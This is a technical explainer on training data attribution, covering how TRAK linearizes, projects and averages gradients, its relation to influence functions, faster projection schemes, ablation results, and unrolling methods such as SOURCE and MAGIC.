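The choice of f determines how much of the problem the linear approximation has to handle, and the log odds are a compromise between two extremes. If f were the loss itself, the approximation would have to cover a curve that flattens from a slope of −0.5 when the log odds are 0 to −0.018 when they are 4. Linearizing nothing would leave all the curvature to the Newton step, which is essentially what Hessian-based influence functions do.

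### Projecting the gradients

Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. The second step multiplies it by a random matrix P with one row per parameter and k columns, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution:

φᵢ = Pᵀgᵢ

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that, with high probability, such a projection roughly preserves the distances between n vectors. For a relative error of ε, k has to be on the order of log(n)/ε², however many dimensions the original vectors have.

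Park and colleagues justify the projection by looking at how the linearized network would train. If it takes very small gradient steps, its output for an example z changes at the rate

df(z)/dt = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ · g(z)

The gradients appear only in inner products, so replacing them with short vectors that have nearly the same inner products gives nearly the same training run. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out in *GraSS* that the lemma does not fully justify the scores, because they also contain an inverse matrix.

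In effect, the projection lets the linearized network move its parameters in only k random directions. The scores are useful only if k is smaller than the number of training examples, n. If k equaled n, the linearized network could adjust its output for each training example without affecting any other, so every training example would have a score of zero for every other one. If k were larger than n, the matrix in the next step would have no inverse. Park and colleagues used k = 4,000 for the 10,000 cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and k = 20,000 for all 50,000 images.

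### The scores from one network

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the projected gradients φᵢ, and let R be a diagonal matrix with the entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The one-step Newton estimate of example i's leave-one-out effect on the target z is

φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the example's leverage. Park and colleagues drop both R and the denominator, because neither improved the predictions in their tests. The score from one network is then

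τ(z)ᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The vector of scores for all training examples is τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ, where Q is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ. These entries are the slopes of the loss without the minus sign. An example to which the network gives a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.5. The probabilities come from the original network, so there is no need to compute the offsets bᵢ. The scale of the random matrix doesn't matter, because multiplying every φ by the same number leaves the scores unchanged.

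Suppose there are three training examples, A, B and C, and k is 2. The target's projected gradient is (1, 0). The table compares TRAK's scores with plain gradient products, which leave out the inverse matrix.

| Example | φᵢ | 1 − pᵢ | Plain gradient product | TRAK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.033 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

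The matrix ΦᵀΦ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying the target's gradient by the inverse gives (2/3, −1/3). The inner products of this vector with the three training gradients are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. Multiplying each one by its example's 1 − pᵢ gives the scores.

B's score changes from zero to a negative number. The target depends only on the first coordinate, which B doesn't affect directly, but C's output depends on the sum of both. If training on B raises the second coordinate, C's loss falls and training on C raises the first coordinate less, so the target's output is lower than it would have been without B.

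The inverse also reduces C's score by two thirds, but A's by only one third. The matrix ΦᵀΦ measures how strongly the training set constrains movement in each direction. Its value is 3 along (1, 1), to which all three examples contribute, and 1 along (1, −1). C's gradient lies entirely along (1, 1), so the inverse divides its product with the target by 3. Half of A's product comes from (1, −1), and the inverse leaves that half unchanged.

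The full Newton formula gives 8.68, −0.40 and 0.80. These have the same signs and order as TRAK's scores but are at least 12 times as large in magnitude, so TRAK's scores are better suited to ranking examples than to estimating the size of their effects. The small training set exaggerates the difference because the average leverage is k/n, which is 2/3 here and 0.4 for CIFAR-10 with k = 20,000.

### Averaging and thresholding

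Scores from one network partly reflect its random seed. The fourth step therefore repeats the calculation for M networks, each trained on its own random subset and with its own projection matrix. The combined score vector is

τ(z) = [ (1/M) Σₘ φₘ(z)ᵀ(ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹Φₘᵀ ] [ (1/M) Σₘ Qₘ ]

Park and colleagues average the two factors separately and then multiply, mainly for numerical stability. This gives a different result from averaging the finished scores. Suppose the first factor for one training example is 0.8 in one network and 0.4 in another, and the second factor, 1 − p, is 0 in the first network and 0.6 in the second. The average of the two products is 0.12, but the product of the averages is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With separate averages, the 0.8 still contributes to the score, even though its network already fits the example perfectly.

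Like datamodels, TRAK uses models trained on random subsets of the training data. Averaging an example's leave-one-out effect over random subsets gives its empirical influence, which Feldman and Zhang estimated with thousands of networks. Averaging over subsets also helps when an example has a duplicate, because some of the networks are trained on only one of the two copies.

Strictly, the Newton formula applies only to the examples a network was trained on, but Park and colleagues use every network to score the entire training set, which worked marginally better. This is possibly because a network usually fits its own training examples, which leaves 1 − p close to zero, while networks that have not seen an example still give it a substantial weight.

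The fifth step, soft-thresholding, moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount λ and sets scores smaller than λ to zero:

- A score above λ becomes τ − λ.
- A score below −λ becomes τ + λ.
- Any other score becomes 0.

With λ = 0.05, the scores in the example become 0.283, 0 and 0.017. The L1 penalty in datamodels has a similar effect and is used for the same reason.

Park and colleagues choose λ separately for each target so that every target has the same number of nonzero scores. For CIFAR-10, they pick the number that gives the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS). With at least 20 networks, they can calculate the LDS using the same networks that produced the scores, since each was trained on a known random subset. For ImageNet, they keep 1,000 scores because a class has about 1,300 training images on average. They skip this step for the cats and dogs task and for QNLI, where it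 did not help. Both tasks have only two classes, and the researchers suggest that an output then depends on a larger share of the training set.

### Captions and masked words

TRAK can use other outputs and losses as long as the loss is a convex function of the output. The weight 1 − pᵢ then becomes −∂L/∂f, the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For regression with the loss ½(f − y)², this is y − f, the target minus the prediction. Tong and colleagues analyze TRAK in this general form.

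CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, learns from batches of correct pairs. For each pair it solves two classification problems, which are to pick the right caption for the image from all captions in the batch and to pick the right image for the caption. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the right choices, the loss is −log p₁ − log p₂. Park and colleagues use the sum of the two log odds:

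f = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + log(p₂/(1 − p₂))

Sᵢⱼ is the similarity that the model computes between image i and caption j. For pair i, the first term equals −log Σ exp(Sᵢⱼ − Sᵢᵢ), where the sum runs over the wrong captions j. This term is high when the correct caption fits the image much better than the other captions. The output therefore depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

Masked language models learn to fill in hidden words. From "Paris is the capital of France", the training procedure might hide "Paris" and have the model predict it from the rest of the sentence. Each hidden token is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes, so the output is again a sum of log odds:

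f = Σⱼ log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ))

where pⱼ is the probability of the correct token in position j. If a hidden name has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the output is 2.2 + 0 = 2.2. Park and colleagues used this output for their fact-tracing experiments with mT5, a language model with 300 million parameters.

When the output f is a sum over hidden tokens, the reduction to logistic regression is no longer exact, because f doesn't determine the total loss the way it does for a classifier with one label per example. Two hidden tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each have an output of 0 and a total loss of 1.39. Tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 have the same output but a total loss of 2.25. The sum is still a convenient summary, but the results of retraining tests justify it more than the algebra does.

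### TRAK as an influence function

The score from one network is also an influence function. With the Gauss-Newton approximation G and damping δ, the estimated leave-one-out effect was

−(1/n) ∇fᵀ(G + δI)⁻¹∇L(zᵢ)

In the projected space, ∇f becomes φ(z). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss becomes −(1 − pᵢ)φᵢ. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to f is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so G becomes (1/n)ΦᵀRΦ. Without damping, the estimate is

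−(1/n) φ(z)ᵀ[(1/n)ΦᵀRΦ]⁻¹[−(1 − pᵢ)φᵢ] = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Replacing R with the identity matrix gives TRAK's formula. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) derives the same correspondence when damping is zero and the weights are equal.

TRAK's curvature matrix gives every example a weight of 1, whereas the Gauss-Newton matrix gives an example with p = 0.5 a weight of 0.25 and one with p = 0.99 a weight of about 0.01. A network that fits its training data well therefore has little Gauss-Newton curvature. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* relates TRAK to a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which consists of products of loss gradients and so weights each example by (1 − pᵢ)². That matrix is proportional to TRAK's only if 1 − pᵢ is the same for all examples.

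TRAK and EK-FAC thus approximate similar formulas, but they differ in several ways.

| | TRAK | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| How it shrinks the problem | Projects the whole gradient to k numbers | Treats layers separately and factors each layer's curvature |
| What it treats as linear | The log odds of the correct class | All of the network's outputs |
| Weights in the curvature matrix | Equal for all examples | Second derivatives of the loss |
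| Damping | None | A constant added to every eigenvalue |
| Networks | Several, trained on random subsets | One or more, usually trained on all the data |

The projection mixes parameters from all layers, so TRAK can account for curvature between layers, which EK-FAC sets to zero. But TRAK uses only k directions, whereas EK-FAC covers every parameter in the layers it handles. TRAK needs no damping because the projection already limits how the parameters can move.

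*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) roughly ranks methods by how faithfully they approximate influence functions, and places EK-FAC above TRAK. But a closer approximation to one network's influence function doesn't necessarily predict the effects of retraining better. TRAK averages over networks trained on different subsets, which brings it closer to what the LDS measures. EK-FAC doesn't include this averaging unless researchers add it.

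### Storing and projecting the gradients

Full gradients are too large to store for a model like mT5. At four bytes per number, the gradient for one text takes up 1.2 gigabytes, and the gradients for the 1.56 million training texts in the fact-tracing experiments would take up 1.9 petabytes. With k = 4,000, the projected gradient for each text takes up 16 kilobytes. The table gives the totals for several of Park and colleagues' experiments.

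| Task | Training examples | k | Storage per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.16 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 4 GB |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 GB |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 15,000 | 78 GB |
| Fact tracing | 1.56 million | 4,000 | 25 GB |

Once the projected gradients are stored, scoring a new target requires only computing its projected gradient for each network and taking inner products with the stored vectors. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has k² entries, which take up 1.6 gigabytes for k = 20,000, and the time to invert it grows with k³. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that nobody seems to have established how k should grow with the size of the network. In the worst case, k would have to grow in proportion to the network's size, and TRAK would lose its computational advantage for large models.

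The random matrix P is harder to handle than the gradients it compresses. For a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, P would take up more than a terabyte. Generating it one block at a time avoids having to store it all, but a graphics processor would still spend most of its time writing the blocks to memory and reading them back.

Park and colleagues wrote a program that computes each random entry of the matrix when it needs it, without ever storing the matrix, and uses that entry for all the gradients in a batch. The entries are pseudorandom, so the same seed reproduces the same projection. They can be normally distributed or take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. The program also splits each gradient into about 100 pieces, projects them in parallel and adds up the results. It ran more than 200 times as fast as the block-by-block version and could handle up to 80,000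 output dimensions without taking much longer.

A dense projection still has to combine every gradient entry with each of the k outputs. A sparse projection avoids most of this work. The version that Hu and colleagues use multiplies each gradient entry by a random sign and adds it to just one of the k outputs. The number of operations no longer depends on k, and the program can skip entries that are zero. Zeros are common in the gradients of single examples because many networks set negative values inside a layer to zero.

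An even simpler method keeps only k randomly chosen gradient entries. Hu and colleagues combine both ideas in GraSS, which randomly selects several times k entries and then applies the sparse projection to them. They tested the methods with TRAK on a ResNet-9 trained on the cats and dogs and a Music Transformer trained on piano performances. The table gives the results for k = 8,192.

| Projection | ResNet-9: LDS | ResNet-9: time | Music Transformer: LDS | Music Transformer: time |
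|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform | 0.475 | 81.9 s | 0.401 | 269.9 s |
| Sparse projection | 0.475 | 17.5 s | 0.386 | 21.3 s |
| GraSS with random selection | 0.455 | 0.4 s | 0.341 | 2.7 s |
| Random selection only | 0.424 | 0.1 s | 0.147 | 0.5 s |

The fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform uses a structured random matrix that requires fewer operations than a dense one. Hu and colleagues report that TRAK's official software uses this transform, although Park and colleagues describe a dense projection. Sparse projection matched the transform's LDS on ResNet-9 and came close on Music Transformer. Random selection alone lost little LDS on ResNet-9 but most of it on Music Transformer.

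For layers that multiply their inputs by a weight matrix, a program can project the gradient without computing it in full. The gradient of such a layer consists of products of inputs and derivatives, which K-FAC also uses. A factored projection shortens the vector of inputs and the vector of derivatives separately, then multiplies the results. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, shortening each vector to 64 numbers reduces the gradient from a million entries to 64 × 64 = 4,096. The two random matrices that do this have 128,000 entries in total, whereas a single dense matrix would have 4.1 billion. For text, the program sums the products over all token positions.

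LoGra (2024) uses such a factored projection. FactGraSS, also by Hu and colleagues, instead keeps a random selection of entries from both vectors, multiplies them and applies a sparse projection to the products. Hu and colleagues tested it on a fine-tuned GPT-2 with ordinary influence functions, treating layers separately. At 4,096 numbers per layer, FactGraSS had an LDS of 0.236 and took 6.3 seconds for the projection, compared with 0.234 and 22.2 seconds for LoGra.

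On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, FactGraSS projected 2.7 times as many tokens per second as LoGra. Computing and saving the projected gradients was only 18 percent faster overall, because projection was no longer the slowest part. Factored projection also doesn't work for every layer. The software library described in *dattri-LLM* (2026), which offers both dense and sparse maps, projects the full gradient in normalization layers. These layers rescale each feature separately, so their gradients have one entry per feature rather than a product for every pair of input and output.

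## Where TRAK's approximations hold and where they break

TRAK needs little computation because it replaces exact calculations with approximations. Park and colleagues measured the effect of several of these approximations by changing one part of the method at a time and recomputing the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Most of these tests used CIFAR-2, which consists of the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. Tong and colleagues derived the size of the errors mathematically for models simple enough to analyze.

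### What the error theory assumes

The theory covers models with fewer parameters than training examples. Training has to reach a unique minimum, and the loss on every example has to have at least a minimum amount of curvature as a function of the model's output. The gradients also have to spread roughly evenly over all directions in parameter space. Linear models meet these conditions, and so do networks with one hidden layer under some further assumptions.

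The networks that people study with TRAK usually don't meet the conditions that its approximations assume. The mT5 model in the fact-tracing experiments, for example, has far more parameters (300 million) than training texts (1.56 million). Many networks also fit their training data too closely for the loss to keep the curvature that the approximations require.

Tong and colleagues compare two extreme cases, one where the target is identical to the training example whose effect they estimate and one where it is unrelated to the training data. The table shows how the effects and errors grow or shrink, omitting constants and slowly growing factors. B is the length of the true parameter vector, which is large in big models.

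| | Target identical to the example | Target unrelated to the data |
|---|---|---|
| True leave-one-out effect | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearization | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the Newton formula | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection to k numbers | (B²/n)(k/d) | (B/n)√(k/d) |

### Linearization

The linearization error is of the same order as the effect itself, so more training data doesn't make it relatively smaller. In a simulated problem with three classes and 200 parameters, linearized effects were typically 1.6 to 1.8 times the true ones. The choice of output probably explains the overestimate. When class scores are linear in the parameters, the log odds of the correct class are concave, which adds curvature to the loss. Linearization discards this curvature, making the predicted change too large. With only two classes, the log odds are exactly linear, so the error disappears.

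An error that multiplies every effect by a similar factor leaves the ranking mostly intact. Tong and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with a logistic regression on 200 random features of each image. The model has 1,800 parameters and classifies 39 percent of test images correctly. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by their exact leave-one-out effects and compared the top and bottom of this ranking with those of the linearized ranking. The corresponding lists shared between 73 and 81 percent of their images. Because the model learns no features, the result can't show how well linearization works for a deep network.

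Park and colleagues tested TRAK's approximations in deep networks by varying when they stopped training and linearized. They used 100 CIFAR-10 networks and k = 1,000.

| Epochs before stopping | LDS | Share of the LDS at 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

Gradients from a barely trained network give poor attributions for the fully trained one, but most of the improvement comes early in training. Stopping at epoch 15 cuts training by 40 percent and lowers the LDS by only 5 percent.

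The choice of gradients for the linear approximation also matters. When Park and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients, the LDS of a 100-model ensemble fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI.

### The leave-one-out formula

In theory, the one-step Newton formula adds an error about √n times smaller than the effect it estimates. In the CIFAR-10 logistic regression, replacing exact solutions of the linearized problem with the formula changed the overlap between the lists by at most one percentage point.

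However, this result applies to the complete formula, and TRAK drops two of its terms. The ablations on CIFAR-2, with k = 2,000, show what the terms do in deep networks.

| Version of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With the curvature weights R | 0.403 |
| With both | 0.430 |
| Without the loss weights 1 − p | 0.391 |
| Averaging finished scores instead of the two factors | 0.416 |
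| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Restoring R makes the predictions worse, although the derivation includes it. This is probably because well-trained networks lack curvature. With R, the examples that a network fits closely contribute almost nothing to the matrix, so the inverse depends on the few that remain. The theory excludes this case by assuming a minimum curvature. The leverage denominator makes no difference in the standard version, but it recovers some of the lost accuracy when R is present.

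The importance of the inverse matrix varies by task and is greatest on CIFAR-2. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes a tool that records compressed gradients while a model trains, and tests it on a small transformer. In that test, plain products of compressed gradients had an LDS of 0.586, and correcting them for curvature raised it only to 0.641.

### Projection

Projection can destroy a ranking that the other steps preserve. In the theory, if k is a quarter of d, a training example's score for an identical target shrinks to a quarter of its original value, but its scores for unrelated targets shrink only to half. The ratio of the first score to the others therefore halves.

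The simulation with three classes roughly follows this pattern. Without projection, the 95th percentile of the scores was 9.0 times as high for identical targets as for unrelated ones. This ratio fell to 5.1 when k was a quarter of d and to 3.9 when k was a tenth of d. A stricter comparison divides the 5th percentile for identical targets by the 95th percentile for unrelated ones. That ratio fell from 1.49 to 0.89 and then to 0.42, so at both projection sizes some unrelated pairs outscored some identical ones.

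The CIFAR-10 logistic regression shows how much the rankings for ordinary test images worsen. The table gives the average share of the true top list that each version found, and the share that random guessing would find.

| Version | Top 1 of 100 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton formula, no projection | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| k = 1,350 (75% of d) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| k = 900 (50%) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
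| k = 450 (25%) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Random guessing | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

At k = 450, the top 50 are hardly better than a coin flip, but the shorter lists are still informative. The bottom lists degrade similarly.

According to the theory, rankings can separate related from unrelated examples only if k is much larger than d/B². This condition describes how k must grow with d/B², but it doesn't give a usable threshold. In the simulation, the scores of related and unrelated examples overlapped at k = 50, even though d/B² was only 2.

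Real applications use far more severe projections. For mT5, k was 4,000, or one number for every 75,000 parameters, and removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores still lowered the model's accuracy more than the alternatives did. The difference may arise because the gradients are not evenly spread, contrary to the assumption. If a network's gradients lie mostly in a few directions, a short random projection can preserve them well, however many parameters the network has.

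Contrary to the theory, the LDS for deep networks on CIFAR-2 rose with k and then fell. Park and colleagues suggest that a low dimension acts as regularization, keeping the linearized network from fitting its data too flexibly. In the theory, a large k does no harm because there are assumed to be fewer parameters than examples, but in a deep network k can approach n. The best k also increased with the number of models, presumably because a larger ensemble averages out the extra noise.

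### Averaging over models

On CIFAR-2 with k = 4,000, TRAK had an LDS of 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. These figures fit the earlier rule that noisy scores lower the LDS by a factor of √(1 + c/E) for an ensemble of E models. The values for one and 100 models imply that c is about 39, so the noise in a single model's scores has about 39 times the variance of the signal. The rule then predicts 0.205 for five models, close to the measured 0.203. It also predicts that 200 models would reach only 0.56 and that larger ensembles would approach a limit of about 0.61.

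TRAK has to average across networks after the matrix inversion. When Park and colleagues instead averaged the tables of gradient similarities from all networks and computed scores once from the result, the LDS on CIFAR-2 fell from 0.499 to 0.120. Apparently each network behaves like its own linear model, and no single linear model can represent them all.

More models can also make up for a smaller projection. If researchers average finished scores over M models with independent projections, Tong and colleagues' condition applies to M × k instead of k. But TRAK averages its two factors separately, which adds a bias equal to the negative covariance between them. This bias distorts the size of the scores, and adding models doesn't remove it. Even so, separate averaging gave a better LDS on CIFAR-2 than averaging finished scores.

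Training 100 networks may take too much compute, so Park and colleagues tried taking several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from each training run. They always used 100 checkpoints of CIFAR-10 networks and k = 4,000.

| Independent runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |
| 6 | 16 or 17 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |

Using five runs preserves 93 percent of the LDS with a twentieth of the training. Total time falls by less, because every checkpoint needs its own pass to compute gradients. Dividing Park and colleagues' reported times by the number of models gives a rough time per model, in minutes on one A100 GPU.

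| Task | Training | Gradients | Total time saved with 5 runs instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 79% |
| ImageNet | 17.5 | 11.7 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 48% |
| QNLI | 8.8 | 55.2 | 13% |

On QNLI, which involves only fine-tuning, computing the gradients takes six times as long as training, so taking several checkpoints from the same training run saves little time. The resulting drop in linear datamodeling score (LDS) is known only for CIFAR-10. Checkpoints from a short fine-tuning run might be more alike and add less to the ensemble.

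### Agreement with datamodel weights

TRAK and datamodels are designed to make the same predictions, so we might expect their scores to match. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 targets, Park and colleagues computed the rank correlation between TRAK's scores and the datamodel weights, using only the training images with nonzero datamodel weights.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| TRAK, 100 models | 0.26 |
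| TRAK, 20 models | 0.19 |
| Influence functions | 0.03 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.00 |
| Random scores | −0.03 |

TRAK is the only method clearly above the random baseline, but 0.26 is low for scores that predict outputs well. Random subsets include each image almost independently of the others, so the inputs to the regression are nearly uncorrelated. The low value therefore can't be due to correlated inputs, which in many regressions can let very different weights produce similar predictions.

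The measure of agreement explains some of the puzzle. A rank correlation depends as much on the order of tiny weights as on the order of large ones, while predictions depend mostly on the large ones. Suppose a target has five weights of 1, five of −1 and 190 spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, with all others at zero. If a method gets the ten large weights right and shuffles the 190 small ones at random, its rank correlation over the 200 nonzero weights is only about 0.14. Its ordinary correlation with the true weights is 0.94, which for additive outputs equals the Pearson version of the LDS. The rank correlation also leaves out images with zero weight, so TRAK gets no credit for scoring them as irrelevant.

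Datamodel weights are also estimates, with their own errors. If two methods make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is the product of their correlations with the true weights. Two methods that each correlate at 0.5 with the true weights would correlate at 0.25 with each other. So both methods can make useful predictions even when their scores agree weakly, but weak agreement is a reason not to rely much on the order of examples lower in TRAK's ranking.

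### Choosing the settings

TRAK has no damping, so the projection dimension k is its main form of regularization. Tong and colleagues outline a version for models with more parameters than examples, where a penalty on large parameters adds a constant to the curvature, much as damping does. The curvature matrix then always has an inverse, but a very small k still compresses the scores of related examples more than those of unrelated ones.

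How much the damping strength matters seems to depend on the setup. Nautival tuned it for LogIX, a library that also corrects projected gradients for curvature. On the small transformer, tuning raised the LDS from 0.633 to 0.639 with one way of initializing the projections and from 0.593 to 0.629 with another. This tuning requires outputs from retrained models, which TRAK users hope to avoid needing.

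Researchers could choose the projection dimension k using the networks already trained for TRAK's ensemble. Park and colleagues used these networks as test data to set the threshold for small scores on CIFAR-10, and the same method could work for k. With a dense random projection, researchers could store the gradients once at the largest k and try smaller values by dropping coordinates, without any new training. The resulting LDS may be too optimistic because the same networks supply both the scores and the test outputs, so it is better suited to comparing settings than to reporting performance.

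### A much lower result on CIFAR-2

Nautival reports an LDS of 0.029 for TRAK with five checkpoints on CIFAR-2 with ResNet-9, while Park and colleagues report 0.203 with five models on the same dataset and architecture. Park and colleagues trained their models on random halves of the data for 100 epochs, used k = 4,000, and tested on 100 subsets with five retrained models each. Nautival gives its figure in one background sentence, which includes a running time of 691 seconds but none of these settings.

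Some differences in setup would be too small to explain the gap:

- **Fewer retrained models per subset.** Going from five runs to one can't reduce the LDS by more than a factor of √5, however noisy the training. That would leave at least 0.091, if the networks in both setups are equally noisy.
- **Checkpoints from a single run.** Five checkpoints may not be five independent models, but Park and colleagues got 0.096 from just one model.

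Changes to the calculation itself could have a larger effect. In the ablation, leaving out the inverse matrix lowered the LDS ninefold, and the same drop would turn 0.203 into about 0.02. With a single model, using only the last layer's gradients gave a correlation of 0.006. Setting k close to the number of training images could also push the scores toward noise. We can't tell from the reported figure whether any of these choices were made.

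Hu and colleagues, who did not develop TRAK, found some support for the original result. They measured an LDS of 0.475 for TRAK with a ResNet-9 on the cats and dogs, although they used a different k and possibly a different number of models. The figure of 0.029 is therefore weak evidence against TRAK. A fair comparison would run both implementations on the same networks and the same retrained subsets.

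## Following an example's effect through training

Influence functions and TRAK use only trained networks. Their formulas leave out when an example appeared in training, how large the learning rate was at that point and whether training had finished. Unrolling accounts for all three because it follows the effect of an example's weight from one training step to the next.

### Training as a chain of updates

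Let wᵢ be a weight that multiplies the loss of training example i. At 1 the example counts normally, and at 0 it is absent. A step of stochastic gradient descent changes the parameters to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σᵢ wᵢ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the batch of examples used at step t. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the final output f(θ_T) with respect to every weight.

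The calculation runs backward from the end of training. It keeps track of a vector a, which measures how sensitive the final output is to small changes in the parameters at the current step. At the end of training, a_T = ∇f(θ_T). Each earlier step requires two calculations:

- The score of every example i in the batch increases by −ηₜ aₜ₊₁ · ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ).
- The vector becomes aₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)aₜ₊₁, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss.

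Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is also its output. θ starts at 0, and the model trains for two steps with a learning rate of 0.5 and the loss ½(θ − z)². The first step uses example A, with z = 10, and moves θ to 5. The second step uses example B, with z = 4, and moves θ to 4.5.

At the end, a is 1. For the second step, the gradient of B's loss is 5 − 4 = 1, so B's score is −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5. The curvature is 1, so a becomes (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5. For the first step, the gradient of A's loss is 0 − 10 = −10, so A's score is −0.5 × 0.5 × (−10) = 2.5. The table compares the predictions with actual retraining.

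| Removed | Predicted change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A and B | −2.0 | −4.5 |

The prediction for removing both fails because B's effect depends on A. B moves θ down from 5 toward 4 after A, but would move it up from 0 toward 4 without A. The scores also depend on the order of the examples. If B came first, θ would end at 6, A's score would be 4 and B's would be 1.

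Satoshi Hara and colleagues applied this calculation to data attribution in 2019 under the name SGD-influence. It needs the parameters from every step, which take up a lot of memory. The optimizer Adam also stores two running averages per parameter. For a language model with 125 million parameters, at four bytes per number, the total is 1.5 gigabytes per step, or 15 terabytes for 10,000 steps. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that the largest model known to have been unrolled exactly by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

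A method called Hydra saves computation by setting the Hessian to zero, so that a never changes. In the example, this would double A's score to 5, because the calculation would leave out that the second step undoes half of the first. Bae, Lin and colleagues found that approximating the curvature accurately is important for good attributions.

### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Bae and colleagues developed SOURCE (Segmented Stationary Unrolling for Counterfactual Estimation) to get most of the benefits of unrolling from a few checkpoints. They divide training into segments and treat the average gradients, the average curvature and the learning rate as constant within each. They also treat the random variation at different steps as independent.

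Under these assumptions, the calculation has a closed form. Take a direction in parameter space with curvature σ, and a segment of K steps with learning rate η. Each step multiplies an earlier change in that direction by 1 − ησ, so the share that survives the segment is approximately

exp(−ηKσ)

For an example used during the segment, adding up the effects of all its possible positions multiplies its gradient by

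(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

The table gives these factors for η = 0.1 and K = 100. The last two columns give the corresponding multipliers in an influence function, without damping and with damping of 1/(ηK) = 0.1.

| Curvature σ | Share of earlier changes that survives | SOURCE multiplier | Influence function, no damping | Influence function, damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
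| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.32 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.90 |

With a single segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence function. The damping reflects how little progress training makes in flat directions before it stops. Researchers can therefore calculate the damping strength from a formula instead of tuning it.

With several segments, an early segment's contribution is multiplied by the survival factors of all later ones. This makes it possible to attribute outputs to a particular stage of training. Suppose a model trains on one dataset and then on another, and the second stage has the values in the table. The effects of examples from the first dataset almost vanish in directions with curvature 1, but persist almost entirely in those with curvature 0.001. An ordinary influence function computed on the combined data can't separate the stages, and it assumes that the final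 parameters are optimal for both datasets.

Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC for the curvature and six checkpoints per training run, which takes six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and needs only one curvature estimate for each. SOURCE averages over random batch orders, so it doesn't require a record of when training used an example, but it also can't distinguish between examples used at the start and the end of the same segment.

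### MAGIC: replaying the whole run

In *MAGIC*, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom compute the derivative exactly, without segments or approximate curvature. They use REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues developed in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). REPLAY computes metagradients, which are derivatives of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training, such as the weights of the training examples.

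REPLAY differentiates each update as the optimizer performed it. For Adam, the vector a also covers the running averages. Standard automatic differentiation software can multiply a by the derivatives of one update without forming the Hessian.

To save memory, REPLAY stores only some of the states and recomputes the others. Training must be deterministic so that a run restarted from a saved state repeats exactly. Suppose training takes 1,024 steps. The algorithm repeats the run and saves the state at the start of each of 32 segments. It then recomputes the 32 steps of the last segment, differentiates backward through them, deletes their states and moves on to the previous segment. For longer runs, the algorithm can divide the segments again.

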